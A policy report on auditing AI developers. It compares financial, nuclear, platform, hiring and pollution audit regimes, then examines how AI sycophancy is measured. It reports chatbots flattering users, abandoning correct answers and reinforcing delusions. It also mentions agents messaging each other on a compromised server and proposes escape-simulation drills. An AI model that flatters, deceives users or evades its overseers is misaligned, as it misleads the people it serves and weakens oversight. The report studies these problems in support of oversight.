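These are all tabletop exercises, in which people discuss an invented emergency. They are a cheap way to find misunderstandings, such as two departments each expecting the other to call the police. But the organisers tell participants that something is wrong, so the exercise cannot test whether they would have noticed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also calls for operational exercises, which use a company's real systems and staff, because existing incident response plans do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI.

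### Secret attacks on European banks

The European Union already requires operational tests in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the financial companies that regulators select must undergo a "threat-led" test at least every three years. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* explains that the European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the tests at the most significant banks. Testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack a particular bank, and they test the systems its customers are using. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to run the tests, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the binding rules.

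A threat intelligence provider, usually an outside firm, studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios. A small group inside the bank, called the control team, chooses at least three, which the authority must approve. The attackers then have at least 12 weeks. The bank's security staff do not know about the test, so it shows whether they can detect an attack. Officials from the authority follow the test throughout.

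If the attackers get stuck, the control team may help them, for example by giving them a password. This saves weeks of work and lets them test the bank's inner defences, but anyone judging the result needs to know about the help.

After the attack, the security staff write their own account of what they noticed, and both sides go through the test together. The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, which allows authorities in other EU countries to accept it. The test has no pass mark, so a bank whose staff noticed nothing for 12 weeks can get the same attestation as one that caught the attackers on the first day.

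The bank must also give the authorities a plan that explains the cause of each weakness, how and when the bank will fix it, and who is responsible. Its supervisors can then check whether the bank has followed the plan. The plan would be much more informative to the public than the attestation, but it is confidential.

An AI developer could test its own staff in a similar way. A control team would release a harmless agent that behaved as though it were trying to escape, and an official would record how long the staff took to notice it. The control team would need a reliable way to stop the agent, and would have to tell the staff it was a drill before they shut down real work or called the FBI.

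### Graded exercises at US nuclear plants

American nuclear plants rehearse emergencies publicly, and regulators grade the results. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules as of 2025, each plant holds a major exercise every two years. President Trump ordered the NRC that May to revise its regulations wholesale, so some details may have changed.

A nuclear plant writes the scenario for its emergency exercise and sends it to the NRC at least 60 days in advance, but the staff taking part do not see it. Scenarios have to vary, because staff who expect every exercise to end with a large release of radiation will start preparing for one before their instrument readings justify it. Over eight years, a plant must rehearse both an attack on the site and an emergency with little or no release.

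NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates state and local authorities. Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once signs of one are available, and another 15 to notify state and local officials. The NRC tracks how often each plant takes these and other key steps correctly and on time. A success rate below 90% over two years normally leads to extra inspections.

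FEMA advises the NRC whether state and local plans give "reasonable assurance" that the authorities can protect the public, and the NRC makes the overall judgement. After a serious failure, local authorities may have to repeat the relevant part of the exercise within 120 days. If the NRC finds a plant's emergency preparedness inadequate and the problems remain four months later, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. A bank that does badly in a threat-led test faces no comparable deadline.

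The plant's staff also write a critique of their own performance, which the inspectors compare with what they saw. A critique that overlooks a serious weakness can count against the plant, even if the exercise otherwise went well. The same rule would be useful for AI developers. OpenAI's staff investigated the compromised server on 5 July and restarted the hacking tests two days later. An inspector who had compared their conclusions with the records might have asked why the agents were sending each other messages.

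## What existing audit regimes have achieved

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire auditors, whom the developers will choose and pay. These audits will make people safer only if auditors are willing to report bad news about their clients and the clients then act on it. Nobody can yet check either condition in Illinois, but the European Union, New York City, the US government and the Indian state of Gujarat have tried comparable schemes.

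### How the EU audits online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, such as YouTube and TikTok. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these services must look for and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content, threats to elections and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. They must also keep a public archive of the advertisements they show and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

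Article 37 of the Act requires each of these services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the company related consulting services in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. As written, these rules are stricter than those in Illinois, which require no cooling-off period.

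For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative makes the overall opinion negative, so a company that sends some confirmation emails late can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores half its duties. Where a conclusion is not "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company must publish a report explaining which ones it will follow and why it rejects the others.

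### The first two rounds

Auditors were willing to report bad news. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 18 of the 19 services in the first round, published in late 2024, received at least one negative conclusion. Wikipedia was the exception. In the second round a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. The pornographic site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion, a few months after the Commission began investigating whether it protected minors properly.

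KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the conclusions on individual duties:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Some of this is probably evidence that audits improve companies' behaviour. For example, on rules about recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, between 13% and 25% of conclusions were negative in the first round, depending on the rule, and none were in the second.

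But there are other possible explanations for the improvement. Each column adds to 100%, so the figures seem to leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge. If they do, a company's record can improve because its auditor stops giving an opinion. The second round also added four services. KPMG audits some of these companies, so it has an interest in showing that audits work, although it does report results that got worse. Negative conclusions on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, perhaps partly because its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once and KPMG counted each judgement several times.

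The auditors were much more willing to fail a company on a narrow duty than on a broad one. In the second round, only 5% of conclusions on whether companies had properly identified their systemic risks were negative, while 45% were positive with comments and 18% of the auditors reached no conclusion. It is easier to prove that an email arrived late than that a company has underestimated the harm its service does to teenagers, and an auditor who tries to prove the latter is more likely to end up arguing with the client.

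### What the auditors did not examine

The biggest gaps concern duties that the Commission was already investigating. When the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, it reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on protecting minors and on manipulative design. EY's reason was that the Commission might have evidence that EY had not seen. As a result, readers learned least about the duties that Facebook was most likely to be breaking. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to withhold a conclusion for this reason, and points out that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. EY could have described what it found and warned readers that the Commission might know more.

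Auditors also avoided interpreting the law. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, but it does not define "frequently". Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel thinks this is surprisingly lenient, but EY had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, that it would not give "opinions of legal interpretation", so it checked whether Facebook followed its own definition. Illinois's auditors will be in a similar position when they check a developer against its own safety framework. Holznagel still sees some value in the reports because they made definitions like this one public.

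The third gap concerns algorithms. EY examined parts of YouTube's recommender system but stated that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. This omission is odd because much of the public's worry about these platforms is about what their algorithms recommend.

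*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok against the same few rules. One rule forbids platforms from using personal profiles to target advertisements at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform could tell minors from adults, but gave no error rate. For Facebook and Instagram, "reasonable certainty" meant the age that users had typed in, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 30 was treated as an adult.

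TikTok's auditors said they could not tell whether users' choices had properly changed its recommendations throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms got positive ones on thin evidence. If this is common, companies have a reason to prefer auditors who don't disclose what they could not check. But the comparison covers only four public reports from the first round, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

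Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users. An auditor could set up some accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and others that behave like adults, then compare the advertisements each group receives. Auditors could do something similar with a chatbot more easily, because they can talk to it.

### How X replaced a critical auditor

EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The social network X instead hired FTI Consulting, whose report was much more critical. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI assessed compliance with duties that the Commission was investigating, and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a company managed systemic risks. It wrote that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems. It also found that X treated its policy of leaving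 some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard, without considering that leaving them up might cause harm.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It hired BDO instead for the second round. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where a duty is under investigation. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second.

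BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO reached no conclusion on ten, including the main duties on systemic risks, because of the Commission's investigations. For another 14, X reported that the relevant situation had not come up in the ten months covered, so BDO checked only how X planned to handle it. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, and it is hard to believe that a network of X's size had no such users. BDO's conclusions on the remaining 51 were all positive or positive with comments, and its overall opinion was negative only because of the ten duties it had not judged.

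Albert thinks X chose BDO because it expected BDO to withhold its opinions. That is plausible, but X may have had other reasons, and some EU rules on auditing require companies to change auditors from time to time. Whatever X's motive, nothing in the DSA stopped a company from rejecting an auditor's findings and then replacing the auditor, and the Illinois Act would not stop an AI developer from doing the same.

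### What the Commission punished

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were genuine and that its advertising archive was incomplete and unreliable. X had also obstructed researchers' access to public data. BDO had reached no conclusion on any of these three issues.

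FTI was more independent than its competitors, but its record was mixed. It criticised X's controls against manipulative design, though its summary does not mention the checkmark. It also found the advertising archive largely compliant, six weeks after the Commission had announced a preliminary finding that the archive broke the law.

The Commission's other cases also have little visible connection with the audits. *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) puts the Commission's total fines at €870 million by December 2026, with 86% from the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress and Temu. The table compares the Commission's actions with what auditors had published on related duties.

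| Company | Commission's action | Earlier audit conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine | Archive largely compliant (2024); no conclusion on any of the three breaches (2025) |
| TikTok | Binding promises on advertising, including a better archive | No conclusion on the duty to keep an archive (2024) |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods | No conclusion on some duties about systemic risks (2024) |
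| Temu | Fine of about €200 million | No audit report published by December 2025 |

This comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, who often stayed silent because the Commission was already investigating. The Commission may also have used confidential parts of their reports as leads. But from what is public, its own investigators appear to have done most of the investigating. The Commission could also force companies to respond, while FTI could only make recommendations. After the fine, X had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

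### The third round, and ChatGPT

Companies had published only some of their third-round reports by 1 December 2026, so there are no overall figures yet. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. This may make it easier for auditors to challenge a company's own idea of what is adequate, which was one of the main problems in the first round.

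The pornographic site Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Its auditor, again FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub's case contrasts with X's because the company kept a critical auditor, which remained critical. But Pornhub still did not introduce the checks after two bad ratings.

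DSA audits will soon cover an AI chatbot, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties, including annual audits, apply to its search function. Because systemic risks include serious harm to mental well-being, an auditor could ask whether OpenAI has properly assessed sycophancy, which Illinois's auditors will have little reason to do. However, it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audit will reach. A user who asks ChatGPT to look up evidence that his neighbours are poisoning him is using the search function, but he may not be if he discusses the neighbours with it all night without a search.

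### Bias audits in New York City

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI tools. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the software is being used. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

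The main calculation is simple. Suppose the appliance shop opens a branch in New York and uses software to choose which applicants to interview:

| | Applicants | Chosen for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.75 |

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. If the software scores people rather than accepting or rejecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

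American employment regulators have long treated a figure below 0.8 as a rough warning sign, so 0.75 should worry the shop. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the shop could publish the figure and keep using the software, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination claim. The calculation leaves out age and disability, and it does not measure whether the software picks good employees.

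Few employers publish audit results or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover screening software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Suppose the shop's manager reads the software's ranking, glances at each CV, and nearly always interviews the top ten. She can decide that the ranking is just one factor among several, in which case she doesn't need an audit or have to publish anything. An outsider looking at the shop's website can't tell whether the shop has no such software, has software the law doesn't cover, or is breaking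 the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

It also makes the published audits unrepresentative. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may be that fair, but employers with worse results had a strong incentive to decide that the law did not apply to them. In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field, and heard that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered themselves exempt. The auditors also had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors.

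New York City did little to find out who was breaking its law on hiring software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies.

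The New York law is weak evidence about whether auditors stay independent, because so few audits are public. It is much better evidence that an audit requirement can fail because companies dispute whether they need an audit. Illinois has reduced this risk by basing its requirement on a developer's computing power and revenue. Those would be harder to dispute than how much weight a manager gives to a ranking.

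### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's experience shows the risk of an assessor relying too much on the company it assesses. In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do this.

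PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In December 2015, Facebook learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Journalists, rather than PwC, revealed the scale of the data transfer to the public in 2018.

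Parts of PwC's report are secret, so it is hard to know exactly what PwC missed or why. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) points out that such assessments could rest largely on what a company's managers told the assessor. An assessor who asks whether Facebook has a procedure for dealing with misbehaving app developers may get an accurate "yes" without learning how badly it works.

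In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. Under the settlement, the assessor must do its own sampling and testing and cannot rely mainly on managers' statements. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. This suggests that the stricter rules helped, though the FTC was also watching Facebook much more closely by then.

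### The Gujarat experiment

These cases differ in too many other ways to show how much it matters whether a company pays its own auditor. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. The researchers changed several things for the others:

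- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, without telling the auditors which ones;
- in the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny pieces of soot and dust). When the engineers measured the same emissions, they found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had decided on the result beforehand.

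Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly about the factories that did not pay them directly, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much readings normally vary between factories. That is a modest drop for a typical factory, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

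The experiment is strong evidence that these changes worked in combination, but it cannot show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have produced most of the effect, though other evidence suggests that who pays the auditor matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before. The audits were not assigned at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

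### What AI regulators could copy from Gujarat

The Illinois Act requires none of the Gujarat reforms, but most Illinois audits may still be accurate. A firm that certified a frontier model before a disaster could lose its whole business, whereas a Gujarat auditor had little reputation to lose. That risk may not be enough to keep audits accurate, however, since PwC also had a reputation to protect.

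Illinois could easily copy central payment by charging each developer a fee and paying the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of people who could measure smoke. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, and one has just worked for the developer while another lacks expertise in biological weapons, only one firm is left to assign. The state could still choose the auditor, which would at least stop a developer from replacing an auditor that criticised it, as X did.

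Repeat checks would work well for some findings about AI and badly for others. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could similarly check from the logs whether a developer tested the version it released, or rerun a saved test on a saved copy of the model. But suppose one auditor reports that a chatbot flatters users in 4% of conversations and another reports 15%. The first may have understated the problem to please its client, or the two may have written different questions. Without an agreed way of measuring sycophancy, a repeat check can't show which explanation is right.

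Enforcement is the other big difference. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report of very high emissions was a serious threat. An AI developer that breaks the Illinois Act risks only a fine it can easily afford. Making its auditor more honest might therefore improve the report a good deal but have less effect on the developer's conduct.

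## Whether sycophancy can be measured well enough to audit

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reward correct answers and another answers people like. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its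 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned their work into a test that a model had to pass before release. Without such a test, the company had to weigh good results against a few testers' unease. It decided to release the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

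OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Which audit would have caught it

The sycophancy came from training, so reading the system prompt would not have revealed it. An auditor who repeated OpenAI's tests would have got the same good results. An annual audit would probably have come at the wrong time, and under rules like those in Illinois it would have focused on catastrophic risks anyway.

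Outside testers with their own sycophancy test would probably have noticed the problem, since it was obvious within days of release. The attorneys general later demanded this kind of testing. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it, so the company might not have sent it to outside testers.

A much simpler check might have worked months earlier. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Without access to the model, an auditor could have gone through the document, asked which test covered each rule, and found that none covered sycophancy.

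Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists other useful questions, such as who approves a release, whether executives' pay depends on user growth, and whether the company has tested how sycophancy affects subscriptions. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even if the evidence is only testers' impressions. An auditor could ask OpenAI for an example of a release it blocked or delayed for this reason.

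### Four behaviours with one name

A company has to decide what to test for before it adds a sycophancy test. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and concluded that the term covers a fragmented set of behaviours. The experts largely agreed that unwarranted praise counts as sycophancy but disagreed about many other behaviours. The table shows four behaviours that the appliance shop's auditor might look for.

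| Behaviour | Example | What a test can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | A customer insists that the return period is 60 days, and the chatbot gives way | The correct answer |
| Praising poor work | A customer plans to run three heaters off one extension lead, and the chatbot calls the plan ingenious | The praise people think the work deserves |
| Endorsing conduct | A customer who shouted at a shop assistant asks if he was wrong, and the chatbot takes his side | Other people's verdict |
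| Reinforcing delusions | A customer says his heater is sending him messages, and the chatbot asks what they say | A written list of good and bad responses |

### Giving up a correct answer

The best-known recent test of this behaviour is *SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues. In 2025 they asked three chatbots questions about mathematics and medicine and then objected to the answers. The objections escalated from simple disagreement to a claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. The rate of sycophancy was about 58%, but according to *PARROT* (2025), most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. The figure therefore mostly reflects chatbots correcting their mistakes. The three chatbots are now out of date, but researchers still use the method.

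Small changes in the wording of the objection can change the result. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval's finding that, on mathematics questions, models give way more often when the user objects before the model answers (61.75%) than afterwards (56.52%). They noticed that the weaker objections differed in content as well as in timing, since the early ones proposed a particular answer while the later ones only told the model that it was wrong.

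Gupta and colleagues added the missing version, a late objection that also proposed an answer. Proposing an answer made models 14 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt the user's answer. When both objections proposed an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. In another experiment, the researchers moved the formatting instruction from the objection to the original question. One model then gave way 19 percentage points more often, and another 8 percentage points less often.

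These figures come from tests of small open models, so they may not apply to ChatGPT. But, as with red-team instructions, a company might be able to improve its score by rewording the test.

A chatbot that abandons a correct answer is not necessarily being sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) points out that an objection may contain real evidence. If a customer says the shop's manager has just promised her 60 days, the chatbot has some reason to reconsider.

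### Praising poor work

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models praise people more than they deserve. Each model received contributions of known quality from imaginary users, such as a five-year-old and an engineer who had both solved the same easy sum. Software scored the praise in each reply and subtracted the amount the contribution deserved, given what one would expect of that user. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a teacher that the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" had "a poetic, contemplative quality".

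Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies by hand to decide how much praise was deserved, then fitted the scoring formula to their labels. By this standard, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate varied much more by subject than by model. Claude overpraised 41.9% of moral arguments but only 1.3% of answers about economics.

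The scoring formula matched the researchers' judgement fairly well. Given one reply they considered excessive and one they did not, it ranked the two correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. However, in the replies the researchers labelled by hand, Claude overpraised slightly more often than GPT-5.4 (18.6% against 17.0%), which reverses the order. Neither comparison is enough for an auditor to conclude which model overpraises less.

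### Endorsing a user's conduct

ELEPHANT, a test from 2025, uses posts from a popular Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers whether they behaved badly. It checks whether a chatbot takes the poster's side when the readers did not. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran it on four recent chatbots.

Klem and Peters started with 1,000 posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. Another AI model judged whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. They also gave the chatbots pairs of posts that described the same quarrel from opposite sides, and counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it cleared both people. This second test does not depend on an AI judge, but the chatbot had to say whether the writer was at fault or not. It would therefore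 fail even if its real assessment was that neither person had behaved badly.

Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software developers, but most people use a website or app. Klem and Peters tried both the API and the website. The table combines all four measures.

| Chatbot | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
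| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault in 82.3% of pairs through the API but only 43.0% on the website. The researchers could not tell which features of the websites caused the differences. An earlier review they cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs, so much of the published evidence may describe versions the public does not use. The shop's chatbot would need its own test, because the shop connects through an API and then adds its own instructions.

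### Reinforcing delusions

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had an AI model play a user drifting into a delusion or conspiracy theory. The model held 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half on ChatGPT's website and half through the API, and the chatbot replied 20 times in each. Two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, including treating a delusion as true, pushing back and suggesting professional help. In one conversation, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vaccines and then a fake official denial.

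On the website, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behaviour. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show how a sensible friend would score.

The results for GPT-5 also changed within two months. When another researcher ran the same 14 scenarios through the API in August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October the proportions were roughly reversed. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. If so, an auditor's August report would have been badly out of date by October.

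### Whether the tests agree

Different tests of sycophancy can put the same model at opposite ends of the ranking. Klem and Peters report that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. *PARROT* describes similar disagreement within a single test, Syco-bench, whose parts correlated with one another at below 0.3 (1 would mean that they ranked models identically, and 0 that they were unrelated). *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) looked inside models and found that agreeing with users and praising them are separable behaviours, so a company might fix one without fixing the other.

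Training can also move the scores in different directions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. The first stage teaches a model to predict text, and the second trains it on examples of good answers. In all three models, the second stage reduced the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers but increased its scores on ELEPHANT and on an older test of whether models echo a user's opinions. For Tülu 3, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 59% to 51%, while the ELEPHANT score rose from 48% to 75%. The developer or a critic could therefore have truthfully reported that training made Tülu 3 less sycophantic or more so, depending on which test they cited.

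The attorneys general partly blamed sycophancy on training with people's ratings. But Yang and colleagues found that preference training, which came after training on example answers, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. An auditor should therefore look at the example answers as well as the ratings. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, which involved a much bigger model and an unusual combination of changes.

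With results like these, a single overall score would not help an auditor much. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same score may have different faults that need different fixes.

### What sycophancy does to users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a less sycophantic one. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the more sycophantic one, much as OpenAI did.

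There is also evidence of a slower effect, summarized in the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from an experiment with 1,500 people. Participants faced choices such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it. Yet chatbot users who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than participants who had not used one. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the sides to move apart.

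A deliberately more sycophantic version brought people together less, though it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than an honest one but still better than none, because it mentions some facts the user had not considered. But the experiment measured average effects on fairly ordinary choices. It would not have detected serious harm to one person in 10,000, and presumably few of its participants were having a psychotic episode.

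### Why a pass mark is hard to set

If a regulator failed any chatbot that gave sycophantic replies more than 5% of the time, the easiest way to pass might be to make the chatbot colder. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people rate conversations with chatbots and found that perceived sycophancy has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to see sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, and they liked excitement but disliked obsequiousness. A chatbot could therefore lower its total score by sounding less excited while agreeing with its users as much as before.

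Raters also disagree about individual replies. In the study of praise, two experienced schoolteachers judged which replies were excessive. Their agreement with each other was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45. In the study of delusions, the correlation between the two research assistants' grades was 0.41. A chatbot that scored close to the 5% limit could therefore pass or fail depending on who graded it.

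Using an AI model as the judge makes marking cheaper but does not settle who is right when the model and human raters disagree. *PersistBench* (2026) compared an automated judge of sycophancy with human ratings of 50 replies. The judge's score matched the human rating exactly for 27 of them, and for 39 the two agreed on whether the reply was acceptable. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complain that research on sycophancy has not examined how people perceive it.

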